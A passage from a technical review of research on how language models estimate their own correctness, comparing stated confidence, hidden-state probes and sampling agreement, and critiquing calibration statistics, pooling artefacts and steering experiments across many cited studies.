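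PopQA may make this easy because its questions fall into classes, such as questions about people's occupations. If answers vary more in some classes than in others, a word counter can learn which classes have more varied answers.

Deeper layers do better than the word counter. The table averages the published figures for the 24 cells that passed the study's checks.

| Questions | Word counter | Probe at its best layer | Difference |
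|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (11 cells) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning (13 cells) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

These differences are probably overestimates. The table includes only cells where the probe beat the word counter at some depth. The best layer's score is also the highest of 21, all measured on the same 100 or fewer questions. The stronger evidence that probes detect more than the wording comes from reasoning tasks, especially GSM8K, where the word counter scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

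### Three ways of asking for confidence

The study collected stated confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2, and a pass 0.

The rank correlation was 0.13 between the numbers and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between the numbers and the choice to answer. All three formats are ways of asking the same model about its chance of being right, so high correlations between them should be among the easiest to get.

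A ceiling effect partly explains the low correlation. In the number format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, so the numbers hardly distinguish most questions. A ceiling can lower a correlation even when the underlying relation is unchanged. For example, if two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.6 and one is recorded only as above or below a level that 87% of cases exceed, the rank correlation drops to about 0.36.

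The ceiling is unlikely to explain everything, since 0.13 and −0.07 are well below 0.36. Bunching in the labels and the two-valued choice would lower the correlations further, but the replies also contradict each other directly. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. A model that was 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet on questions where the models had stated 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time.

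*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two confidence formats in 20 large models. In one, the model kept or withdrew each of its answers to 524 questions. In the other, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Cacioli ranked the models in each format by how well their confidence separated right from wrong answers, and the two rankings had a correlation of .00. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.44 to 0.44. The correlation is across models, not across answers to the same questions, and the two formats used different question sets. The result is a reason not to assume that a model's score on one format and task carries over to another, but it cannot show that format alone is responsible.

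Cacioli also describes how the software that reads the replies can create a false result. When it found no number in a reply, it recorded 50. This happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for GPT-oss-120B, which appeared to have an AUROC of 0.53. Among its replies that did contain a number, the AUROC was 0.80.

### Good calibration with little information

To compare the three methods fairly, Ghosh and colleagues took the 842 test questions from ten cells that had all three scores, converted each score into a probability of being correct, and computed its Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If forecasts fall into bins, the Brier score splits into three parts:

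$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ questions, with average forecast $f_k$ and share correct $o_k$, and $\bar{o}$ is the overall share correct. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the bins differ in accuracy, meaning the forecasts separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The expected calibration error, a common metric, averages the gap between forecast and accuracy over the bins and ignores resolution.

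| Score | Calibration error (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error of the three and agreement the highest. Agreement nevertheless has the best Brier score and stated confidence the worst, because agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence. Always predicting 28%, the overall share correct, would give perfect calibration, no resolution and a Brier score of 0.202. Compared with that baseline, the Brier score is 15% lower for stated confidence, 25% lower for the probe and 28% lower for agreement.

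The calibration errors also depend on the number of bins. With 10 bins instead of 15, the probe's error falls to 0.034, almost the same as the 0.033 for stated confidence. On the larger but unmatched sets of test questions in the original plan, the three errors were between 0.036 and 0.043 and did not differ significantly, so the results did not show the predicted ranking.

The same bunching undermined the attempt to classify disagreements. With a cutoff of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues counted 90 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement, all from two cells, and 9 of the reverse. This imbalance is weak evidence of underconfidence, because in eight of nine cells the converted stated confidence never exceeded 0.5 and so could not count as high.

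### How pooling creates agreement

Across the whole test set, the correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe's score was 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated both scores separately in each cell. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells.

Suppose a model gets 70% of an easy set right and 15% of a hard one, and two scores contain no information about individual questions. Calibration replaces a score with the accuracy observed at that score, so both scores become about 0.70 for every easy question and about 0.15 for every hard one. They then correlate almost perfectly in the pooled data, even though neither distinguishes between questions in the same set.

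If two scores are unrelated within cells and have the same variances, their pooled correlation is

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + w^2}$$

where $b$ is the standard deviation between cells and $w$ the standard deviation within them. A correlation of 0.83 requires only that $b$ be about 2.2 times $w$. Calibration makes this more likely, because it shrinks a weak score toward each cell's average. This second trap can lead a researcher to report strong convergence between two measures that share only the knowledge of which question set they are looking at.

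Pooling may also affect the Brier table. If accuracy varied between the ten cells with a standard deviation of 0.18, that variation alone would produce a resolution of 0.032, which is the entire resolution of stated confidence. Such variation is plausible, since accuracy ranged from 13% to 59% across five of the reasoning cells. It would raise the resolution of the other two methods by the same amount, so their advantage within cells could be much greater than two to one.

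The useful correlations are those within cells. The probe correlated moderately with agreement in most cells, while raw stated confidence had little relation to either. The correlation between the probe and agreement was expected, because the probe was trained on labels computed from sampled answers.

### Stated and internal confidence in 30 models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with pooling in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On eight classification tasks, it compares the model's stated confidence score, from 0 to 10, with the probability the model gave its chosen option. When both measures were averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Across individual questions within a combination, the mean correlation was 0.135.

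Even the 0.48 correlation comes largely from pooling base and instruction-tuned models, because the instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both measures. The correlation was 0.26 within base models and zero within instruction-tuned models. The question-level correlation is the relevant one for a system that decides which answers to withhold.

For open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy from five samples, reversing the sign so that a positive correlation means agreement. The following table shows averages of their results for ten pairs of models, along with other correlations between methods or formats. The last row comes from *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), which found little or no relation between stated and internal measures in two models that translate text.

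| Study | Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Two formats of stated confidence | −0.07 to 0.25 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Stated confidence and a probe for spread, pooled and uncalibrated | 0.09 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stated confidence and option probability | 0.135 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stated confidence and semantic entropy, trivia, instruction-tuned | 0.40 on average (0.15 to 0.59) |
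| Zhang and colleagues | The same, base models | 0.19 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same on CoQA (questions about a passage), instruction-tuned | 0.08 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same on CoQA, base models | −0.03 on average |
| *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* | Ratings of single words and token entropy | 0.04 to 0.14 |

The trivia results show that stated confidence can follow the spread of answers fairly well. The prompts may have kept the other figures low, because the example answers in both open-ended tasks included confidence scores that the researchers chose at random. A model that imitated the examples would have learned to state arbitrary numbers. Base models depend more on examples, which might be why their correlations are lower.

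Irrelevant remarks also changed the models' stated confidence. In a test on three models, praise before the question raised the average confidence score from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10 and reduced the correlation between the score and option probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and nonsense also raised the score, but by less. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

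### Supplied answers and the model's own

Published comparisons of how well these methods predict correctness seem to contradict one another. Ghosh and colleagues found agreement slightly more informative than their probe. In a June 2026 study, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on four question sets, while no sampling method exceeded 0.541.

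The difference arises because the methods evaluated answers from different sources. The June experiment attached a true and a false answer from the benchmarks to each prompt and fed each combination to the model, so the probe could read a hidden state that depended on the answer. The sampling methods generated new answers from the prompt alone.

Under that design, sampling cannot separate true answers from false ones. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the supplied answers are Canberra and Sydney. If seven of ten samples agree, both versions of the item get a score of 0.7. Every true item is therefore paired with a false item that has the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5 apart from luck in the sampling. The paper says that the methods answer "different questions" and calls the link between sampling diversity and the truth of a supplied answer weak, but when every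 question appears with both a true and a false answer, there is no link.

The supplied answers may also partly explain the probes' near-perfect scores. On HaluEval, where another language model wrote the false answers, the probes scored at least 0.997, but a simple measure of how widely the model's first block spreads its attention scored 0.87 to 0.94. The true and false answers may therefore differ in something that is easy to detect early in the network, such as length or overlap with the background passage. A classifier given only the text would have tested this.

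*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five groups of methods for estimating confidence on eight open models. It tested judging a given statement separately from predicting whether the model's own answer was correct. Sampling was left out of the first task because it cannot score a given statement. On the second, which used PopQA questions, trained probes did best and nearly every other method, including consistency among ten samples, was close to chance.

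Probes can beat sampling even when the model's own answers are the target. But Mahaut and colleagues trained their probes on about 11,000 labelled PopQA questions and tested them on the same set, where the wording of the questions alone may reveal a lot. They also measured consistency by averaging pairwise entailment scores, without grouping answers by meaning. Phillips and colleagues, with 700 training questions per set, found that sampled semantic entropy did better than correctness probes on trivia. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on how much labelled data the probe gets, how closely the test questions resemble the training questions, and how the samples are scored.

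### Probes that learn from other probes

Probes trained on correctness also beat stated confidence in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, which tested five open models on facts, logic and mathematics. On the same test questions, the best probe's AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.11 before the model answered and by 0.07 to 0.15 afterwards. Its calibration error was lower by 0.17 to 0.20 on facts and logic.

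The probe's advantage in AUROC is better evidence than its advantage in calibration that the hidden states contain something the stated confidence leaves out. The probe was trained on correctness labels, while the stated confidence was used as given. Recalibrating the stated confidence with the same labels, as Ghosh and colleagues did, would remove much of its calibration error. But a recalibration that keeps the order of the scores cannot change AUROC.

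The paper's main experiment tries to give a probe on the question the benefit of a probe on the finished answer:

1. Train a teacher probe to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer.
2. Record the teacher's probability for each training question.
3. Train a student to predict that probability from the hidden state before the answer.

| Domain | Ordinary probe before answering | Student | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
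|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 58% |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 72% |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 53% |

The figures are AUROCs for correctness, and the last column is calculated from the other three. The paper reports 66%, 59% and 32% instead, perhaps because those are averages of the shares across models.

The student has the same input as the ordinary probe, so its advantage must come from its training targets. A yes-or-no correctness label is a noisy sign of the model's chance of success, and the teacher's probability is probably a smoother one. The student did better than the ordinary probe with only 25 training examples, but the method needs more data than that because the teacher used the full set of correctness labels. The teacher did not learn from repeated samples, so the result is not evidence about agreement labels.

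### Training stated confidence to match the samples

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) reports an attempt to make stated confidence reflect repeated sampling. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers for each question determined a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The model was then fine-tuned to give its most common answer followed by that target.

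The pre-registered plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with targets close to 95%. The model learned to output 95% regardless of the question. Its AUROC for correctness fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and the plan's rules required stopping.

A second version, designed after this failure, used all 2,000 questions. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the gain.

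The trained model does not express degrees of confidence. Its stated confidence was 5% on 494 questions, of which it got 22% right, and 95% on 498, of which it got 77% right. Its accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training, so the improvement may partly come from a change in its answers. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC was only 0.616.

The paper says that stated confidence recovered 77.5% of the signal in ten samples, dividing 0.774 by 0.999. Since guessing already scores 0.5, a better calculation is

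$$\frac{0.774 - 0.5}{0.999 - 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

A linear probe on the original model's hidden states had scored 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle layer. Fine-tuning thus closed most of the gap between the stated confidence's score and the probe's.

The training shows that a small model can learn to state a prediction of its own success on similar questions. It cannot show that stated confidence and sampling measured the same property before the fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning created the match. The trained model might also recognize kinds of question that it usually gets right, as a word counter could, and the shuffled control does not rule this out. The experiment does not test agreement labels, because its targets count correct samples.

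Independent evidence would have to come from something the training did not target. For example, the trained confidence might fall when rewording a question makes the sampled answers vary more, even without further training on rewordings.

### Why the scores disagree

Random error alone seems unlikely to explain the low correlations between methods. If two methods measure the same property with reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$. Cacioli repeated the MMLU test on GLM-5 after three months, and the model's stated confidence on the same questions correlated at 0.71 with the first run. Taking 0.71 as the reliability of stated confidence and assuming 0.8 for the other method, the expected correlation is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.135, which two equally reliable methods would produce only if each had a reliability of about 0.135.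 GLM-5 is much larger than most of the models they tested, so its reliability may differ from theirs.

Restricted range is a more plausible explanation, particularly for small models whose stated confidence is nearly always high. Zhang and colleagues consider the spread and average of the scores the main influences on how well the measures match, but in their regression one extra point of standard deviation on the 10-point scale went with a correlation only 0.04 higher. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the spread fell by about half a point in the 14-billion-parameter base models. That would lower the correlation by about 0.02, but the average correlation for the family fell by 0.12. The option probabilities of instruction-tuned models also bunch near 1, and restricted range in both measures may lower the correlation more than the regression can show.

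A ceiling can hide a relation between two measures, but it would not normally make them move in opposite directions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) looked for opposite movements by asking Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, then either repeating the question, suggesting a wrong answer, or giving the right one. Tran tracked four scores: stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens, a probe trained on correctness after the first answer, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to judge its answer.

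| Second message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Challenges and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Challenges and states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

After the first answer, P(True), the probe and token probability all had AUROCs of about 0.85 for correctness. After the challenge with a wrong answer, P(True) was still at 0.86, but the probe had fallen to 0.65 and token probability to 0.63. A comparison using only the first answers would have missed this difference.

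Two scores can share a component and still respond differently to a message, because each may contain a contaminant of its own and the message may change only one contaminant. Tran's argument that measures which respond to different messages cannot all estimate one underlying confidence is therefore too strong. The probe's training data also contained no second turns, so part of the change in its score may be due to unfamiliar input. The exact pattern is specific to this model, and on three of four others the probe's average fell when the user simply asked again. But the scores moved differently from one another in other models too, which is enough to show that one cannot replace another.

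The evidence therefore best supports the explanation that each method adds its own systematic variation and that ceiling effects make the stated scores look even worse. It is harder to tell whether the methods also measure different constructs, because the main comparison changes the method and the construct at the same time. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe on the spread of answers but asked the models about correctness. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, the correlation between probe scores and stated confidence is therefore between different traits measured by different methods, and it should be low even if both methods work. The disagreement among the three formats is stronger evidence against stated confidence, since all three ask about correctness. To test the probe properly, a researcher would also have to train one on correctness and ask the model how many of ten new answers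 would match.

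## Interventions on the model's internal states

A probe can predict a model's behaviour well even if it detects only a by-product of earlier computation that nothing later depends on. Experimenters can test for this by changing the hidden state while keeping the prompt fixed, since the behaviour will change only if it depends on that state. A claim that a probe is valid in the causal sense requires this kind of evidence. Kossen and colleagues added a background passage to the prompt, which is a less specific test because it changes almost every hidden state at once.

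### Attention blocking and activation steering

A token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens through attention. At each layer, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and sums their contributions in proportion to these weights. In attention blocking, the experimenter sets chosen weights to zero, so that, for example, the last token of a question might receive nothing directly from the name in it. The experimenter then measures how much the output probabilities change.

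Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ is often the average hidden state in one condition minus the average in another, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a linear probe with weights $w$ is applied to the same hidden state, steering changes the probe's weighted sum by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$. Because this change follows from arithmetic alone, only the model's later behaviour is informative.

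### Errors driven by learned associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used attention blocking to sort a model's errors. A model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama and Chicago together may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association would give a correct answer to a question about where he taught law. Other errors have no such basis, as when a model names a random city for a person it has hardly encountered. The sorting had four steps:

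1. Ask a model for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, and record its most probable answer.
2. Block attention to the tokens of the person's name, and compute the output probabilities again.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved.
4. Call an error associated if this shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

The measure of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the output distributions before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average,

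$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ when they have no outcome in common. For LLaMA-3-8B, the procedure gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The first three rows show results for probes trained on correctness, separately for each kind of error. The last row uses five samples per question at temperature 0.7.

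| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person (Wikipedia page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Consistency of sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

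They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, and only weakly whether the answer is true.

The high figures need careful interpretation because the sorting relies on an intervention. Every unassociated error has a shift no larger than the average for correct answers, while the correct answers fall on both sides of that average. If half of the correct answers lie above it, a probe that used only the size of the shift would rank that half above every unassociated error, and its AUROC would be 0.75 even if it guessed on the other half. Popularity, which requires no hidden states, also reached 0.87, so much of the probes' success may come from signs of how well known the person is.

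The low figures for the trained probes are harder to explain by the sorting. Associated errors all lie above the cutoff, so a probe could have reached 0.75 on them too by predicting an error whenever the shift was large, but none did. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee some of the attention results, and they report two further interventions that they did not use for labelling. Corrupting the hidden states of the name, or of the last token, disturbed associated errors and correct answers similarly, and disturbed unassociated errors much less.

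The consistency row shows that associated errors are nearly as consistent as correct answers, which bears directly on agreement labels. It is fairly safe to infer that a probe trained on agreement would give many of these errors high scores, though Cheang and colleagues did not train one.

These errors are also concentrated among popular people, whom users are more likely to ask about. Based on the published shares, they make up about 1% of errors on the least popular people and 29% on the most popular. Fine-tuning was also less effective on them. A model trained to refuse when it would make an unassociated error refused in 82% of new cases, while one trained on associated errors refused in only 33%.

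### Perpendicular probes for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a probe for accuracy with a probe for stated confidence. The accuracy probe predicted the share of correct answers among 50 samples, using hidden states from a prompt that asked only for a solution. The confidence probe predicted the confidence rating the model gave when a different prompt asked only for that rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in its target on test questions, and the confidence probe up to 85%.

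The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between these two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model encodes accuracy and stated confidence separately, and that stated confidence is poorly calibrated because the model does not use the accuracy information it encodes.

Perpendicular weights do not imply unrelated scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states across questions, the scores of probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ correlate at

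$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

If a hidden state has only two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, one probe can read the first number with weights (1, 0) and another the second with weights (0, 1). Their scores correlate at 0.8, even though the cosine between their weights is 0. Conversely, probes with weights (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) have uncorrelated scores, even though the cosine between their weights is −0.62.

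The cosine is guaranteed to equal the correlation only when the numbers in the hidden state all have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Real hidden states are far from meeting these conditions. In Miao and Ungar's data, 200 of the 3,584 directions accounted for more than 96% of the variance.

Two probes for the same property can also point in different directions. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They built one direction from differences in hidden states and another from the output weights of words that tend to open cautious or confident answers. Both directions separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was 0.11. By Miao and Ungar's reasoning, the two directions would represent different constructs.

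Another problem is that the two probes used states from different prompts. The accuracy prompt ended with instructions for writing an answer, and the confidence prompt ended with the word "Confidence:". The earlier work on evaluation probes found that a prompt's wording can change a probe's direction even when the intended construct stays the same. Miao and Ungar also found a prompt effect in a second pair of accuracy and confidence directions, each computed as the difference between average hidden states in high and low cases. The cosine between these directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution.

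The change in instructions is a simpler explanation for this reversal than the one they give, which is interference from reasoning. The prompt asked for the rating first, and they say they used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned.

Miao and Ungar partly address the covariance objection in an appendix. They extracted several directions for each target from matched hidden states and searched for the combinations whose scores correlated most strongly on test questions. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance. These results are much better evidence of separation than the cosine because they depend on how the scores vary across questions.

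It is still not decisive, because the accuracy directions uniquely explained only 17% to 28% of the variance in accuracy, well below the main probe's best figure of 55%, and a weaker measure of accuracy will correlate less with anything. A more direct test would apply both original probes to the same hidden states and correlate their scores. A weak correlation would also fit the low correlations between stated confidence and other measures in the same-question comparisons.

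### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar also changed stated confidence by steering with a vector that did not come from the probe's weights. To build it, they asked each question under 11 versions of the prompt, most of which told the model how cautious or confident to be, and subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. On mathematics questions, steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% to 18% in one direction and 86% in the other. A vector built from mathematics questions also changed stated confidence on trivia, although for Qwen it moved the average only between 53% and 64%.

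The vector clearly influences the model's statements, but it may do so by having the same effect as an instruction to sound cautious, since the contrast came largely from such instructions. The interventions were also very large. At the strongest setting shown, the added vector was three-quarters as long as a typical hidden state. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

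Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the stated confidence would match the probe's prediction. For Llama, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9% to 3.7%. As with fine-tuning on probe scores, the resulting match is not evidence for the probe.

### Detection without correction

If a probe's direction marks wrong answers, pushing the hidden state the other way might correct them. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether answers to 500 trivia questions were correct, then steered at the last token of the prompt, using the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength.

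The probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability of the generated answer had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the probe's. Roy and colleagues suggest that the probes may have found something that only correlates with errors, or that steering at one layer and one position may be too limited. They say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their experiments.

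A third possibility is that the procedure was faulty, since the correction rate was exactly zero. The rate was also zero when answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, although resampling alone should correct a few wrong answers. The paper reports no positive control, which would be a test using a direction already known to change the model's output, so the steering may have had no effect at all.

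In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer medical exam questions ten times each, and labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least 60% of the ten answers to that question were correct. A probe separated these errors from other errors with an AUROC of 0.67. Liu then tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. As a control, Liu used the same code to steer the model toward refusing requests. This did change the model's behaviour, so a programming fault is an unlikely explanation.

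Erasing the direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions changed it by only 0.3 points. Liu argues that the direction overlaps heavily with others that the model needs to solve the questions, so changing it does damage without fixing the error.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) started from a much stronger probe. On mathematics problems, it predicted whether solutions by Qwen2.5-3B were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. They subtracted the probe's direction during generation:

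$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the component along $\hat{w}$, and larger values reverse it. Across two models, the largest gain was 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting cost the 3-billion-parameter model 6 points. Patching did more harm. When they mixed in equal parts a hidden state from a correct solution, that model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. A state from another solution differs in much more than correctness, so the drop mainly shows that the mixture disrupted the computation.

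In another test, which is more informative about the probe, they generated 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. Accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice (70% against 72%). The probe scored an AUROC of 0.95 across problems but had little ability to choose between solutions to the same problem, which suggests that much of that score reflected the problems' difficulty.

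### Why failed steering does not make a probe invalid

Yuan and colleagues compare their probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. The comparison is apt because measurement and steering depend on different causal links. On the causal account, a probe's score is valid if the attribute affects the hidden state and the hidden state determines the score. Steering tests whether the hidden state also affects the behaviour, which a valid score does not require.

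There is also little reason to expect steering along a confidence probe's direction to correct a model's answers. If a hidden state correctly indicates that a model is unsure of Australia's capital, removing that indication does not give the model the answer "Canberra". The same vector would have to change "Sydney" to "Canberra" on this question and a wrong date to the right one on the next, but a vector that marks uncertainty contains no information about either answer. If the direction represents uncertainty, steering along it should change how much the answers vary, how often the model abstains or what confidence it states.

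Even when the outcome is sensible, the result depends on which of many adequate directions the experimenter uses. Galeone and colleagues built one direction from hidden states and another from output weights, and the two detected invented entities about equally well. Adding the hidden-state direction made the model fabricate more answers about invented entities, while adding the output-weight direction cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. Because the two were nearly interchangeable as measures, we cannot tell from their opposite effects whether either is valid.

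The result of an intervention also depends on where it is made. The model may compute the information in one place and hold copies in others, so changing one copy may have no effect while the original still reaches the output.

### How a model produces its stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced such copies in Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence phrases, followed by a final colon after which the model gave its rating. A token can receive information only from tokens before it, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that follow. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, changing that state should have little effect on the rating.

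The effect of steering depended strongly on which token was steered. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

Patching led to the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values, ratings that had been high fell to the lowest phrase. Restoring only the original state at the line break brought back part of the confidence. The researchers also copied the line-break state from a low-rated question into a high-rated one, and the rating fell although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-rated question had little effect, so the state seems to contain information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

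The researchers blocked attention between tokens to trace how information about confidence reaches the rating. With a short prompt that asked for a digit, blocking the line break's access to the answer around layers 22 to 28 changed about 20% of the ratings. Blocking the colon's access to the line break around layers 30 to 36 changed about 21%. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed only about 10%, the same as a control. The model therefore seems to gather information about confidence as soon as the answer ends, store it at the line break and retrieve it when it gives a rating. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between.

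Linear probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the token after the line break, even though steering and patching that token had no effect on the rating. This is the most important result for interpreting probes, because someone with only the probe results would have had no reason to treat that token differently from the line break.

Kumaran and colleagues also found no effect from steering or patching at the last token before the answer, where researchers often place probes for entropy. They take this as evidence that the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it. The design limits that conclusion, because the answer was already in the prompt and the intervention could not change it. In ordinary use, the state before the answer helps to choose the answer, and can affect stated confidence that way. Still, the result suggests that probes placed before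 the answer might disagree with stated confidence partly because stated confidence draws on a state that forms later. The hidden states at that later point explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on the answer's token probabilities.

### Why successful steering does not make a probe valid

The experiments on Gemma show that a state at the line break helps to produce the stated confidence, but not that this state measures the chance that the answer is correct. The answer stayed fixed, so steering changed the rating without changing whether the answer was correct. The unsteered ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71.

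Steering also had a strong effect on abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The steering vector was the difference between the model's hidden states on questions where it strongly preferred one of the real options to abstaining and those on questions where it barely did. The added vectors were at most 6% as long as a typical hidden state, much shorter than Miao and Ungar's. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest setting in one direction to 7.0% at the strongest setting in the other.

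The paper reports that about two-thirds of this effect passed through a shift in confidence from the fifth option to the real ones. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because confidence here means the output probability of each option, and the model always chose the most probable one. It abstained only when that was the fifth option, so any change in abstention required a shift in those probabilities.

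Steering along this direction controls the model's willingness to answer very effectively, but the direction only weakly predicts which answers are correct. The model was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered under low-confidence steering and 53.7% under high-confidence steering. If the answers it gave under low-confidence steering stayed the same, it was right on about 51% of the additional questions it answered under high-confidence steering, which is only about 8 points lower.

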